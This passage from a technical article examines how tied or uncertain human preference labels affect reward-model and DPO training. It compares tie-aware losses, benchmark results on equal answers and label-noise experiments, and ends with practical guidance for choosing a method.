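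These ties were all inferred from automatic scores, not reported by people who compared two responses and saw no difference. Two translations with equal BLEURT scores may differ in ways a reader would notice. In the summary data, a small gap in a model's scores may mean only that the model failed to learn a clear human preference.

### Evidence from other tie-aware methods

Guo and colleagues developed TODO (ICLR 2025), another version of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper model. They set α to 0.5, which implies that evenly matched responses tie only 24% of the time. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, where ties came from equal GPT-4 scores, and on Chatbot Arena, where ties came from human votes. The table shows how often the trained model preferred the winning response in new pairs without ties.

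| Training data | Ordinary DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Ties lowered the accuracy of ordinary DPO on both datasets, in line with Chen and colleagues' result. They lowered TODO's accuracy on UltraFeedback but raised it on Chatbot Arena, where the ties came from people. The Chatbot Arena result is the best evidence here that human ties can help, but it is weak. Differences of one or two points could be due to chance in a test with 1,500 pairs, such as the UltraFeedback test.

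The comparison may also understate the value of ties. The UltraFeedback training sets all had 20,000 pairs, so in the version with 20% ties, 4,000 tied pairs replaced pairs with a winner. Chen and colleagues instead kept their clear pairs and added the tied ones.

Some of TODO's advantage doesn't come from ties. It often beat ordinary DPO even when the training data contained no ties, in which case TODO is just DPO with a fixed margin. Trained without ties, Mistral averaged 71.0 on six general tests with TODO and 66.2 with ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO's average rose to 70.6 with 10% ties and fell to 65.6 with 30%, which looks more like variation between training runs than a steady effect of ties.

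Liu and colleagues used two language models to identify pairs in HH-RLHF whose responses were equally good. One found 847 ties and the other 3,553, out of more than 160,000 pairs, so the number of ties depended heavily on the judge. The team's tie-aware DPO beat ordinary DPO most clearly when both were trained only on tied pairs. In that test, ordinary DPO was trained entirely on arbitrary winners, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods compare on a normal mixture of tied and untied pairs. The researchers name the lack of human-labelled ties as their main limitation.

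A simpler method needs no new model. The trainer counts a tie as half a win for each response, as Chatbot Arena's organisers did for their rankings:

loss for a tie = -0.5 × log( P(A preferred) ) - 0.5 × log( P(B preferred) )

The loss is lowest when the two responses' scores are equal. On average, it has the same effect as letting annotators choose by coin toss, including the bias towards small score gaps, but without the random errors in individual labels.

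Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, compared this method with dropping ties. They trained models on 10,000 comparisons of possible next states to predict what happens next in small puzzle games. Including ties had a small and inconsistent effect. In the game Sokoban, including them reduced average error from 0.115 to 0.086 with one way of choosing comparisons but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 with another. Most differences were smaller than the uncertainty in the results.

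In that study, a program supplied the labels and declared a tie only when two predictions had exactly the same error. The study involved no language models and no human annotators, who might overuse or underuse a tie button. It shows that even accurate ties can add little to training, but it didn't test the effect of noisy human ties.

Tie-aware losses are also used outside text. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for generated video, starting from a Bradley-Terry loss with ties. They found that easy pairs, such as a real video against a generated one, taught the model to rely on superficial cues and made it less sensitive to small differences. They therefore ignored an easy pair once its score difference exceeded the running average difference for close pairs.

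That is almost the reverse of the scaled loss, which gives the clearest preferences the most weight. Close pairs should get more weight when careful annotators can see the difference, as Cheng and colleagues' five professional annotators presumably could, and less when many of the labels are guesses.

### Testing whether a reward model treats equal answers equally

Ordinary accuracy tests can't show whether a reward model has strong preferences between equally good responses, because every test pair has a winner. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with its Ties subset, 102 prompts that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

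The first part of the score is whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and the second is whether the difference between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.2, "blue" 3.9 and the incorrect answer "brown" 3.5. It passes the first part but fails the second, because "blue" is only 0.4 above "brown" while "red" is 1.1 above "blue". A language model trained on these scores would learn to say "red" more strongly than it learned to avoid "brown".

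In the 2025 results, the reward model with the best overall average, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 81.2 on Ties. The model that came third overall had the best Ties score, 90.6. Another Skywork model scored 96.6 on spotting off-topic answers but only 67.4 on Ties. Someone choosing a reward model should therefore look at the Ties score separately.

Some published averages leave out the Ties prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, used only the other 1,763 cases because it evaluates models on prompts with one correct response.

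The subset covers only short questions whose answers are clearly right or wrong, so a good score doesn't show that a model will treat two long, evenly matched responses alike. The tie-aware DPO studies by Chen, Liu, Guo and their colleagues predate the test, so they don't show whether training on ties improves the score.

### Wrong labels on close pairs

Wu studied how much errors on close pairs matter by reversing labels in HH-RLHF and training two small reward models on the result. The models learned almost nothing when the 30% of labels with the smallest score margins were reversed, but they still learned most of what they otherwise would have when the 30% with the largest margins were reversed. The smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin reversals, 23% after the large-margin reversals, and about 20% after a random 30% of labels were reversed.

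Wu's explanation is that close pairs drive most of the learning, which is true when the labels are correct. But a reversed label pushes the model in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.88 at a gap of 2 and only 0.5 at a gap of 0, so under the plain loss we would expect reversing the easy pairs to do more damage.

The experiment also differs from annotators guessing, because Wu reversed every label in the group, while a guess is wrong only about half the time. If the original labels had been random, reversing them would have made no difference. The damage from reversing them suggests that many small-margin labels contained real information, which is an argument against discarding them automatically.

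Wu connects this result to the swapped-choice experiment, in which people missed 91% of the swaps (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. Wu argues that if people are least attached to their choices on close pairs, unreliable labels will be concentrated on those pairs, where they do the most harm.

The human part of the study can't confirm this because it excluded near-identical pairs, those whose texts differed by 10% or less in edit distance. The link between weak preferences and missed swaps comes from AI judges. A judge's preference was counted as weak if it chose the response that human annotators had rejected, but the judge may simply have been confident and wrong.

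Nor is 91% an error rate for labels, because a missed swap would not have changed the choice that the participant had already made.

Wu's results for random errors are easier to apply. Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered the smaller model's test accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses had already begun to shrink. This difference halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. If annotators guess on 30% of pairs, about 15% of all labels will be wrong. A trainer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss the shrinking score difference.

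### Choosing a method

The right starting point depends mainly on what the annotators could record:

| Labels | Where to start |
|---|---|
| One forced choice per pair, without grades | Use the plain loss. Relabel a sample to find out how many choices are unstable. |
| Forced choice with grades | Use the scaled loss, and give "negligibly better / unsure" a very small weight or none. |
| A tie button, with few ties (under about 10%) | Drop the ties. |
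| A tie button, with many ties | Compare dropping them with counting each as half a win. Try a tie-aware loss if the size of score differences matters. |
| Several labels per pair | Train on the share of annotators who chose each response, with a tie as half a vote for each. |
| "Both bad" | Ask annotators to choose the less bad response, or drop the pair. |
| "Cannot judge" | Send the pair to an expert, or drop it. |

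The 10% figure is a rule of thumb, not a research finding. Pairs that annotators firmly disagree on don't belong in any of the tie rows, even if the votes split evenly. Recording them as ties would hide the disagreement, so the trainer should keep the individual labels.

When using DPO, the trainer should never pick an arbitrary winner for a tie. Chen et al. and Guo et al. both found that doing so made ordinary DPO worse in most of their tests, and dropping the ties does no harm.

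None of these studies settles whether human ties are worth using, so anyone with many of them should run a comparison:

1. Before training, set aside about 1,000 pairs with a clear winner and several hundred ties, each with at least three labels.
2. Train one model without ties, one with ties as half wins and one with a tie-aware loss. Use the same clear pairs for all three, so that adding ties doesn't remove anything else.
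3. Train a fourth model without ties but with a fixed margin equal to α. If it does as well as the tie-aware model, the margin explains the gain.
4. Repeat each version with at least three random seeds.
5. Measure accuracy on the clear pairs. Then divide the typical score difference on ties by the typical difference on clear pairs, because the losses produce scores on different scales. A lower ratio is better if accuracy hasn't fallen.
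6. Keep the simplest version unless another beats it by more than the variation between seeds.
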